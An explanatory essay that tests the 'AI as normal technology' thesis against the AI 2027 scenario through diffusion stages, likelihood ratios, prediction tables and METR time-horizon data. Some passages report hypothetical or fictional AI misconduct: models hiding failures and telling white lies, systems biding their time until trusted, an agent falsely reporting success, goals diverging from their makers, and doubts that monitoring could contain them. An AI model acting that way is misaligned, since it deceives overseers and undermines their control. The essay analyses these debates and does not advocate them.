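# AI as Normal Technology: Checking the Thesis Against the Record of 2023 to 2026

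## The normal-technology thesis and the view it opposes

"AI as normal technology" is the thesis that artificial intelligence will change society over decades, through the same stages as electricity and the internet, and that people will remain in control. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute on 15 April 2025 for a symposium on AI and democratic freedoms. Twelve days earlier, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had made the best-known case for the opposing superintelligence view in *AI 2027*. On this view, AI will soon automate AI research, broadly surpass people and transform the world within years. Commentators have paired the two texts ever since, though the timing was a coincidence.

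### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI "normal" sets no limit on its importance. Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning that people use them across most of the economy and that they prompt many further inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture, common to hopeful and fearful forecasts, of AI as something like a separate species that shapes its own future. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he expects AI to transform cognitive work as earlier machines transformed mechanical work. He expects this to take decades, because so many things have to go right between a more capable model and a changed economy.

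Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool and argue that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence is a poor guide to its effects on society. They predict that it will stay a tool for the foreseeable future and that its large economic effects will arrive slowly. This is their median expectation, and they attach no probabilities to it. Their prescription is that people should keep control of AI, which they believe is possible without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough.

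Combining the three makes the thesis harder to test. Steve Newman shared a draft of his commentary, Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, with Narayanan and Kapoor. He reduces their position to a prediction that no fast path leads to AI general and intelligent enough to depart from the pattern of past technologies, and a choice by society not to abandon caution and take people out of the loop. If companies did give their systems sweeping powers and the world changed in three years, the prediction would have failed, but Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that people had ignored the prescription.

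### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The prediction rests on a causal chain. A model's capability is what it can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Narayanan and Kapoor place further stages between capability and any effect on society, and they think the speed of each stage is limited. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan pairs every stage with an example from software and a way of measuring it.

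| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks, i.e. standard tests |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product improves people's work |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic indicators |

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. The essay stresses that herding limits their improvement, because researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the field sidelined neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades, in a passage that Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, quotes and disputes in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They add that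 one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the last decade despite well-known limitations. The number of machine learning papers doubles in under two years, but they doubt that this makes the field replace its central ideas any faster.

Data is another limit. Narayanan argues in his slides that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing, which requires users. The essay contrasts games with driving. AlphaZero, a chess program, needed about three hours of play against itself to surpass every human in history, because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars followed a similar loop (better software allows more driving, which yields better data) but took over two decades, because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. If most valuable work resembles driving, the first stage cannot get far ahead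 of the later ones.

Turning a capability into a product means, for example, turning a model that can write code into an editor that programmers can depend on all day. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that people expect software to do the same thing each time once they have learned how to use it, and that developers are still working out how to meet that expectation with unreliable language models. He and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap. They blame it for the slow arrival of useful AI agents, systems that run on a language model and take many actions in software towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. Test scores hide the gap. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that score is little evidence of whether it can practise law. The essay also criticises coding tests because their self-contained problems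 leave out much of what software engineers do.

Early adoption begins when people other than professional programmers start making small apps by describing what they want. Here the limits are learning curves and safety. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their restatement of that September, distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available to users, from diffusion, the spread of actual use: how many people use it, for how long and for what. An internet company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Diffusion takes longer, and their example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after these came out, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on a given day. (In the conversation with O'Reilly, Narayanan gives that figure for the free tier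 and under 7% for paying users.)

Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can injure people. The health-software firm Epic built a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

Adaptation is the last stage, in which organisations, jobs and laws change around the technology. Narayanan argued to O'Reilly that if AI could one day generate a complex business application from a written request, it would make no sense for a vendor to build one program and have thousands of clients bend their work to fit it. Developers would instead learn what each client needs and generate software for that team or even that person. This would fundamentally change business software and bring new contracts, new roles and new ways of buying. He expects it to take decades, for reasons that have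 "little to do with the rate of AI capability improvement". Institutions can be slower still. The September restatement gives the example of American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

### The factory and the electric motor

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the electrification of factories as evidence for their claim that the last stage is the slow one. Paul David, the economic historian who made this example famous, used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity.

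A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove the machines through a system of shafts and belts. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, whatever the order of the work. According to the History News Network, productivity barely improved when owners replaced the steam engine with an electric dynamo. It rose once firms realized that, with electricity, they no longer had to arrange a building around a single source of power. They laid factories out on one floor, ordered the machines so that materials flowed smoothly from one to the next, and gave each worker a small motor to start and stop at will. Workers who made more decisions needed more training, and firms wrote different contracts to encourage them to take responsibility.

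All this took about four decades. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive at the turn of the century, according to David's paper, as cited in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Devine (1983) puts steam at around 80% of capacity at that date and electric motors at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory. Productivity in American manufacturing surged after the First World War, and David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* attributes this to the new kind of factory that the dynamo made possible. Some accounts put the lag at thirty years. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *What we get wrong about technology*, for example, counts from the 1890s, when the technology was ready. Steam had also been slow to produce gains. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose findings the IMF (2025)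 summarised in its magazine, dated them to after 1830, since steam-powered sectors were at first too small a part of the economy to have much effect on the total.

The case is good evidence that a better power source brought little benefit until managers reorganised the work, but it is much weaker evidence for the forty-year timescale. Factory owners had to pay for new buildings and machines, whereas a firm can start using a language model immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion "slightly faster". Newman raises a larger doubt, which he attributes to people who expect rapid change. Earlier technologies forced jobs to change, but a sufficiently flexible AI might fit into jobs as they are, which would make much of the reorganisation unnecessary.

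### The opposing chain

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the group and wrote the scenario with colleagues. Their argument starts from a different first step, the use of AI to do AI research. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, progress speeds up further progress. This is called recursive self-improvement, and most of their argument depends on it.

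In *AI 2027*, AI companies build what co-author Eli Lifland described on the Lawfare podcast as a "superhuman coder", a system as good as the best human programmer but much faster and cheaper. Research then speeds up, because programming is a large part of running AI experiments. By mid-2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has automated most of its research and sped up its progress tenfold, so that a year's advance at the old pace takes about five weeks. This leads to Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and by the end of 2027 to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, whose goals no longer match those of its makers.

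Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a forecast of the date, which overstates the authors' confidence. Lifland said in episode 50 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the end of 2025, the three authors who gave medians for what they call strong AGI (artificial general intelligence that can do virtually everything people can, only faster and cheaper) put them at 2030, 2033 and 2035.

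Alexander's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor addresses the slow stages directly. He expects the self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce models that make present estimates of what AI cannot do irrelevant. He argues that Narayanan and Kapoor judge diffusion by the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and courts buying prediction software, when the most aggressive ones determine its speed. The adopters that matter most in the scenario are the AI companies themselves, governments and the military. An AI company needs nobody's permission to use its own model and has staff who are good at using it, so it faces few of the barriers that slow a hospital. He adds that a company with superintelligence could use it against the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

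He is also unpersuaded by the argument about limits on learning. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so he attributes the two decades that self-driving cars took to how inefficiently present systems learn from data, and he sees no reason why that inefficiency should last. In the rest of his reply, he defends superintelligence as a meaningful idea, doubts that monitoring and restrictions would hold a system much more capable than its overseers, and urges governments to prepare for risks even when they are speculative or distant.

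The two sides sometimes draw opposite conclusions about doctors' use of AI. Alexander, himself a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions as a sign that AI has bypassed the institutions that were supposed to slow it down. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but for uses that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Neither figure measures how much AI changed any doctor's decisions, which is what the argument depends on.

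Alexander's point about AI companies is harder to answer from history, because a laboratory that improves its own tools skips most of the chain. His point depends on research inside the laboratory being enough on its own. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a later joint statement that Narayanan and Kapoor also signed, sets out where the two teams agree and differ. They agree that automating part of AI research shifts the bottleneck to another part, so progress speeds up but not dramatically. They also agree that strong AGI, if built and deployed within the next decade, would not be normal at all. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect full automation of research to bring a dramatic acceleration. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI could come only from a long feedback loop with the real world, which would set the pace.

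### The restatement of September 2025

By September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor felt that many readers had mistaken the thesis for a claim that AI progress would stall. Some found it more convincing after GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. By the same reasoning, they wrote, a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against the thesis.

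Narayanan and Kapoor restated the core of their thesis as a causal framework. A long chain separates AI's capabilities from its impact, and benefits and harms arise when AI is deployed, so people can intervene at many points along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor called this "a very weak claim" that strikes many readers as almost tautological, and said that anyone who shares this causal picture already subscribes to the thesis.

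That undersells the restatement. Few people would deny that a technology has to be used before it changes anything, and Alexander does not. But the restatement also claims that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so no amount of self-improvement in their design can remove them. *AI 2027* denies this, so the claim is not a tautology. The prediction of "decades" isn't one either, though Alexander complains that it is never turned into a date. Based on the thesis's comparison with the gap between industrialisation and electrification, he guesses it means 50 to 100 years before something beyond normal technology arrives.

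Narayanan and Kapoor do not treat self-improvement as a crux, and they think the field is nowhere near it, though the later record casts some doubt on how far off it is. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", a sudden break with the earlier rate of progress. In the restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against taking a position midway between their view and that of *AI 2027*. They regard each view as a coherent whole whose assumptions support one another, so if they are mistaken, they expect to be "wrong wholesale" rather than slightly wrong.

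## Which predictions tell the two views apart

People who disagree completely about 2035 can still agree about nearly everything in 2026, so much of the evidence from these years fits both views equally well. The likelihood ratio helps identify the observations that matter. It is the probability of an observation if one view is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. A prediction tells the two views apart when its outcome has a ratio far from 1.

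Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives the superintelligence view and the normal-technology thesis a 50% chance each. Something then happens that had a probability of 0.6 on the superintelligence view and 0.3 on the thesis. Because the event was twice as likely on the superintelligence view, the odds become 2 to 1 in that view's favor, and the reader should now give it 67%. If the event had a probability of 0.8 on both views, the reader should stay at 50%, however impressive the event was. Events that fail to happen also count as evidence. If the first event had not happened, the reader should have lowered the superintelligence view to 36%, because the probability of the event not happening was 0.4 on that view and 0.7 on the thesis.

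The ratio only compares two views, and both could be wrong. Readers also have to be careful about multiplying ratios, because if one new model breaks five records, that is closer to one observation than to five.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can give a well-founded probability of AI catastrophe, because there is no set of similar past events to count, as insurers count car accidents, and no precise model to calculate from, as in poker. This is a good objection to anyone's starting odds, but it has less force against the ratio. We can ask people who hold each view what they expect to see, and a rough answer is often enough to tell whether the ratio is near 1.

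### Why most evidence so far changes little

A year after the two texts appeared, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question. The economic record has not settled it, partly because Kokotajlo and colleagues also imagined a fairly ordinary 2025 and 2026. In their scenario, AI personal assistants struggle to find users in mid-2025, and companies fit unreliable agents into their work where they can. By late 2026, AI has taken some jobs and created others, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and the US Department of Defense is adopting AI slowly because of its bureaucracy. They based the scenario up to this point mostly on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. AI-accelerated research starts to change these trends only in 2027, and they say their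 uncertainty grows substantially from there.

Modest productivity figures and clumsy agents in 2026 are about equally likely under both views, so they do little to tell the two apart. Narayanan and Kapoor would say the same of rapid capability growth.

The speed of progress does help tell the two views apart, because Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis allows progress to be fast or slow, while the argument of *AI 2027* depends on its being fast. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that fast progress has a probability of 0.9 on the superintelligence view and 0.5 on the thesis. A reader who starts out giving the superintelligence view a 50% chance should then raise that to 64% if progress is fast and lower it to 17% if progress is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor found the shift towards their thesis after GPT-5 strange, but it was the right response for a reader with good grounds to think that progress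 was slowing, though one release was thin evidence of a slowdown.

The *AI 2027* team treats progress as evidence. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo and Larsen each pushed back their median date for strong AGI by two years, and Lifland pushed his back by four. Lifland and colleagues attribute the shifts to events since publication and to improvements in their timelines model.

### What both teams expect before strong AGI

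In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a Washington think tank, where they looked for near-term predictions on which the two camps strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then brought the two teams together to write a joint article, which Asterisk magazine published that November.

Lifland and colleagues agree that AI could soon saturate most existing benchmarks, matching or beating human experts on every task in them. They think a single system might do this by 2027 or 2028 on all the capability benchmarks in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 technical reports, and even on all three versions of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests.

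They also agree that none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably carry out a request such as "book me a flight to Paris" on an ordinary website. Their standard for reliability is a travel agent, who may choose an inconvenient departure time but will not send the customer to London by accident. An AI system might fail to navigate the airline's website, book nothing and then report success. They expect that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that early that year people will still do most jobs and AI will not yet be able to discover new science independently.

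All this assumes that strong AGI has not arrived. Until it does, both teams broadly regard AI as a normal technology. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland add that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier if it takes a long time to go from matching top people at many jobs to matching them at nearly all. They also agree "only barely" that strong AGI will probably not come before 2029.

Both teams expect everything on this list, so seeing any of it happen will do little to show which view is right. They disagree about what comes next. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think AI's basic unreliability will plausibly be fixed within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* team thinks it more likely than not that companies will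 automate AI research and achieve superintelligence within a decade.

The arrival of superintelligence by 2035 would come close to settling which view is right, but its absence would leave substantial doubt. Suppose the probability of arrival by then is 60% on the superintelligence view and 5% on the normal technology view. Both figures are illustrative, since the published wording is only "more likely than not." A reader who began by giving the two views equal odds should then give the superintelligence view 92% if superintelligence arrives by 2035 and 30% if it doesn't.

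### Eight predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like normal technology, but they seldom say what would count as failure. Most of the failure conditions in the table are therefore inferences from their arguments.

| Prediction | Authors and date | What would count as failure | Can anyone judge it in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
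| AI's transformative effects take decades | Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | Strong AGI developed and deployed by about 2035, a condition they accept, or a transformation on that scale by another route | No. It could fail early, but it cannot succeed for many years |
| Uptake stays slow in high-stakes tasks | Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | Rapid adoption for decisions in, for example, medicine or criminal justice | Partly. Usage data exist, but there is no agreed threshold |
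| AI does not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events | Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | A clear, repeated lead over trained teams that use simple software | Yes, apart from how big a lead is "meaningful" |
| AI does not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest | Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | A clear lead in tests where the people persuaded lose something that matters to them | Partly. Many tests put little or nothing at stake |
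| People keep control without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs | Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | Ordinary safeguards fail to contain a system, with catastrophic results | Not yet, since both views are compatible with the absence of a catastrophe so far |
| AI's role in AI research grows gradually | Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | A sudden, lasting jump in the pace of research once AI does it | Partly. AI companies hold most of the data |
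| AI speeds up the leading company's algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026 | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | A speed-up well below 50% | The date has passed, but outsiders cannot measure it directly |
| A superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and AI surpasses all people at all tasks by the end of the year | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Neither arrives on time | No |

Several of these predictions are more informative if they fail than if they hold. A clear AI lead in forecasting or persuasion would seriously undermine the thesis, because Narayanan and Kapoor think people already perform near the limit of what is possible in both. The lack of a lead in 2026 would be only weak evidence for the thesis, because *AI 2027* does not have AI surpassing everyone at everything until the end of 2027. The predictions are also somewhat imprecise, since Narayanan and Kapoor say it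 is unclear how much allowance to make for known human weaknesses, such as poor calibration (probabilities that do not match how often things happen) in forecasters and limited patience in persuaders.

Small incidents of deception are weak evidence on control, because both views allow for them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and they call it "a mere engineering problem". Kokotajlo and colleagues have their fictional models telling white lies and hiding failures well before any of them turns against its makers. Stronger evidence would come from a system that proves reliable in minor tasks and then causes catastrophic harm once people trust it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations weed out dangerous systems by testing them in less critical work before handing over anything consequential. Those who hold the superintelligence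 view worry about systems that pass such tests by biding their time.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about high-stakes tasks doesn't cover military AI, which they exclude because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. That is a fair reason, but the military is one of the places where Alexander expects fast adoption, so the thesis as written leaves out one of the cases where its opponents are most likely to be right.

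The dates in *AI 2027* are also less firm than they look. In July 2025 its authors pushed their median for the superhuman coder back by a year and a half, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility, so its failure to appear by March 2027 would now fit their forecast. They also think the progress they describe for 2027, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone, could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster, which means it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years from January 2027.

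### The assistant that would change Narayanan's mind

Some of the best candidates for a test that separates the two views come from *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan that Asterisk published in April 2025. They discussed what each would need to see. Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks the transition to very powerful AI could take only a few years. Narayanan complained that forecasters prefer yes-or-no questions, which have to be narrow. He would rather choose a set of indicators for each worldview, gather data and judge which worldview fits better. He thinks this method can test the claim that the external world limits the speed of AI development, which is too vague for the forecasting site Metaculus.

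Cotra asked Narayanan whether a fairly general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, would change his view of how quickly AI would affect the real world. It would have to work out of the box, and send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. "That would definitely be a big shift", he replied. He recalled that when GPT-4 came out, everyone expected such assistants within a week. Developers then ran into unreliability, high costs, missing context and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in something it reads. Narayanan said that if developers overcame all of these barriers within a year or two, even for one application, it would significantly change his evaluation. He did not say that he would give up the thesis.

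The test can tell the two views apart only if an assistant passes it. If no such assistant exists when Cotra's window closes at the end of 2026, its absence would be weak evidence against either view, since *AI 2027* has assistants struggling in 2025 and both teams later said they could imagine failure as late as 2029. Cotra also fears that AI companies will use AI mainly to speed up AI research and won't bother to build a great assistant because it would be much easier to build afterwards, which makes failure even less informative. Whether anyone has met the test depends on how dependable agents are in daily use.

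Cotra and Narayanan also disagreed about why agents are unreliable. Narayanan expects developers to improve reliability gradually, through real use. Cotra suspects that AI still falls short of people in one or two key abilities, such as noticing its own errors and learning from few examples. Once it matches people in those, she thinks, agents could become reliable quickly. Narayanan thought slow improvement most likely but conceded that it was "not logically required". If Cotra is right, years of unreliable agents are weak evidence that agents will still be unreliable the following year.

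She then asked him to imagine seeing inside the AI companies and finding that they were rapidly giving AI authority over a broad range of work, with systems leading teams, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. This is surprising, because earlier in the debate he had predicted that effects on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. The two answers are consistent if an AI company counts as an example of an organisation adopting AI. Its managers have to learn what to delegate and change how their staff work, and if they can do so very quickly, it becomes harder to believe that every other organisation needs decades.

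### Whether any evidence could refute the thesis

Many people suspect that no outcome could count against the thesis. Slow adoption would fit the way technologies normally spread, and fast adoption could be explained as the same stages taking less time. The September restatement gives this objection some support, because it makes a causal picture the core of the thesis, and that picture is compatible with any speed of adoption.

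The word "normal" adds to the confusion. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, called the label clever but predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects that Narayanan himself expects AI to automate a broad range of workers' tasks and increasingly large portions of their occupations, which would be highly abnormal. Its author would also regard human-like machine minds as conscious persons with a claim to legal rights. At least where the economy is concerned, this is a dispute about a word, because two people who agree that AI will gradually automate most work over several decades would expect the same observations, whether or not they call that normal.

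In the restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a worldview can seem tautological to the people who hold it and still contradict another that seems just as tautological to its own adherents. They also say they are specific where they think they can be. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think scenario forecasts are meaningful only to someone who already holds the other view. In the joint article, they accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean that the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful".

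These replies answer the objection for part of the thesis. A claim that would fail if strong AGI arrived by 2035 is refutable, and so are the claims about forecasting and persuasion. The objection still holds for the speed of diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor call the adoption rate of new AI applications "a key metric to track" and say they have seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where there is no regulation. But they don't say how fast adoption would have to be to contradict the thesis. A threshold matters because the two camps can't agree even on present data. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that each side seems to become more certain as more evidence about adoption comes in.

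Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison of AI with factory electrification suggests a threshold. If firms across most of the economy had rebuilt their work around AI by the end of 2032, ten years after ChatGPT's release, they would have taken about a quarter as long as factories did with electricity, and it would be hard to keep saying that AI was following the pattern of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor have not agreed to any such threshold.

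The opposing view has a similar weakness. Lifland told AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working a scenario out in detail and offering specific hypotheses is still valuable, even if a particular one is unlikely. This is a reasonable defence of writing *AI 2027*, but it also lets Lifland and his co-authors miss a date, move it and keep their theory, as they have done once. They are easier to test on the AI Futures Project blog, where Alexander's window for the start of recursive self-improvement closes in about 2035. Their claim about what happens next would also fail if AI companies fully automated their research and progress did not accelerate dramatically.

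### The indicators each side has proposed

Some of the indicators below have a number and a date attached, and others would need someone to decide what counts.

| Indicator | Proposed by | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of AI in high-stakes tasks, including how intensively people use it | Narayanan and Kapoor | None stated |
| Agents reaching the capability needed to transform a particular field | Narayanan and Kapoor | Not yet set in September 2025 |
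| A general personal assistant | Cotra and Narayanan | Works out of the box in 2025 or 2026 |
| An agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, however slow and expensive it is | Cotra and Narayanan | Reliable enough for the task; no figure |
| A real-world skill developed purely or mostly in a laboratory | Cotra and Narayanan | Any one skill, such as driving |
| AI's authority inside AI companies | Cotra and Narayanan | Team-lead roles, procurement decisions, significant sums |
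| The balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity | Cotra and Narayanan | A shift towards attackers as AI improves |
| The speed-up of algorithmic progress from AI | Kokotajlo and colleagues | 1.5 times in early 2026, 3 times in January 2027, 4 times in March 2027 |
| Time horizon | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Software tasks that take a skilled person years, at 80% success, by March 2027 |

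A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kokotajlo and colleagues got their figure by extending a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and assuming it would keep speeding up. The length of coding tasks AI could handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. They combined the trend with estimates of how far METR's tasks fall short of real work. Lifland, Larsen and Kokotajlo also count results on RE-Bench and HCAST, two sets of research-engineering and software tasks, as important evidence of how close AI companies are to automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that high scores on such tests mean the underlying work will be easy to automate.

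The speed-up of algorithmic progress is the prediction most central to the dispute. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would have made in a week and a half without it, including the time spent waiting for experiments to finish. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to computing power, so a multiplier of 1.5 would make overall progress about 25% faster if computing power grew as before. The multiplier measures speed relative to research without AI, so at a multiplier of 100, researchers would still reach diminishing returns and physical limits, but 100 times sooner.

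The multiplier can't be inferred from the amount of code AI writes, either. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company's AI workforce of March 2027 is equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress still speeds up only fourfold, because other steps, such as deciding which experiments to run, limit the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor might easily accept a multiplier of 1.5, since they expect AI's part in AI development to keep growing. A lasting multiplier of 10 would be much harder to reconcile with their view, because they expect bottlenecks such as a lack of real-world data to hold back self-improvement.

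A laboratory experiment could test the same bottleneck, the need for real-world practice. Narayanan said the most convincing experiment would develop a real-world skill with little or no such practice, such as driving or drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client. Cotra described how AI companies might hope to do this. After ten million attempts at various video games, a system might need only 10,000 examples of real work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million.

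Narayanan illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors. He plays each new model and lets it go first, so he always wins. When he asked why he was so good at the game, models credited his skill at reading robot minds. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini identified that he was choosing moves to counter its own but still got turn-taking wrong. He thought better reasoning would not make up for this sort of missing context, but said experimental evidence to the contrary would shift his views.

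Narayanan wanted a regular cybersecurity contest between automated attackers and automated defenders. He modelled it on the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which ended in 2016. The defending systems had to respond in seconds and keep a complex system secure continuously. A trend in the attackers' favour would persuade him that there might be a level of capability beyond which developers should consider slowing down. The contest results would bear more on whether people can keep control by ordinary means than on how fast AI spreads.

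Some measures that look promising fail as AI improves. Cotra mentioned Steve Newman's proposal to track what share of live issues AI, rather than people, solves on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. As AI learns to solve one type of issue, programmers will hand it every issue of that type, leaving only those it cannot solve. The share could therefore stay below 100% however capable AI became.

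Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which benchmarks AI agents, into an early-warning system for when agents cross the thresholds in the table. They consider crossing a threshold necessary but not always sufficient for a transformative effect. Once agents have crossed one, weak technology can no longer explain slow change, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about non-technical barriers can be tested much more strictly.

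The two teams said in November 2025 that they were also developing shared metrics. Their hardest problem may be getting the data, because AI companies own the data on research speed-ups and on how much authority AI has inside the companies. Both teams want the public to learn about the latest capability trends quickly, and Cotra and Narayanan agreed on measures to make AI companies more transparent.

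## How fast AI capabilities grew, and whether they jumped

Most arguments about the speed of AI progress involve METR's chart of time horizons. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues extended the chart's trend to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive, and critics often start by objecting to that extension. In 2026, METR changed the tasks used for the chart, corrected a statistical mistake and found that the best models had become too capable for the test to measure well.

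### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on each task. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, which limits the effect of any single very slow attempt. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own test runs. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Software marks the results, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating.

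METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. If a task takes people a time t, the agent's predicted chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours and the 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.6. On the same curve, the model would still fail one in ten tasks that take a person about 18 minutes.

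The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelance contractor would be, and someone who already knew the project would often have been faster.

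### From three minutes to a working week

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on newer tasks |

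The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which switched to a larger set of tasks. The next two come from later METR results. The last comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news report on METR's update of 20 November 2026.

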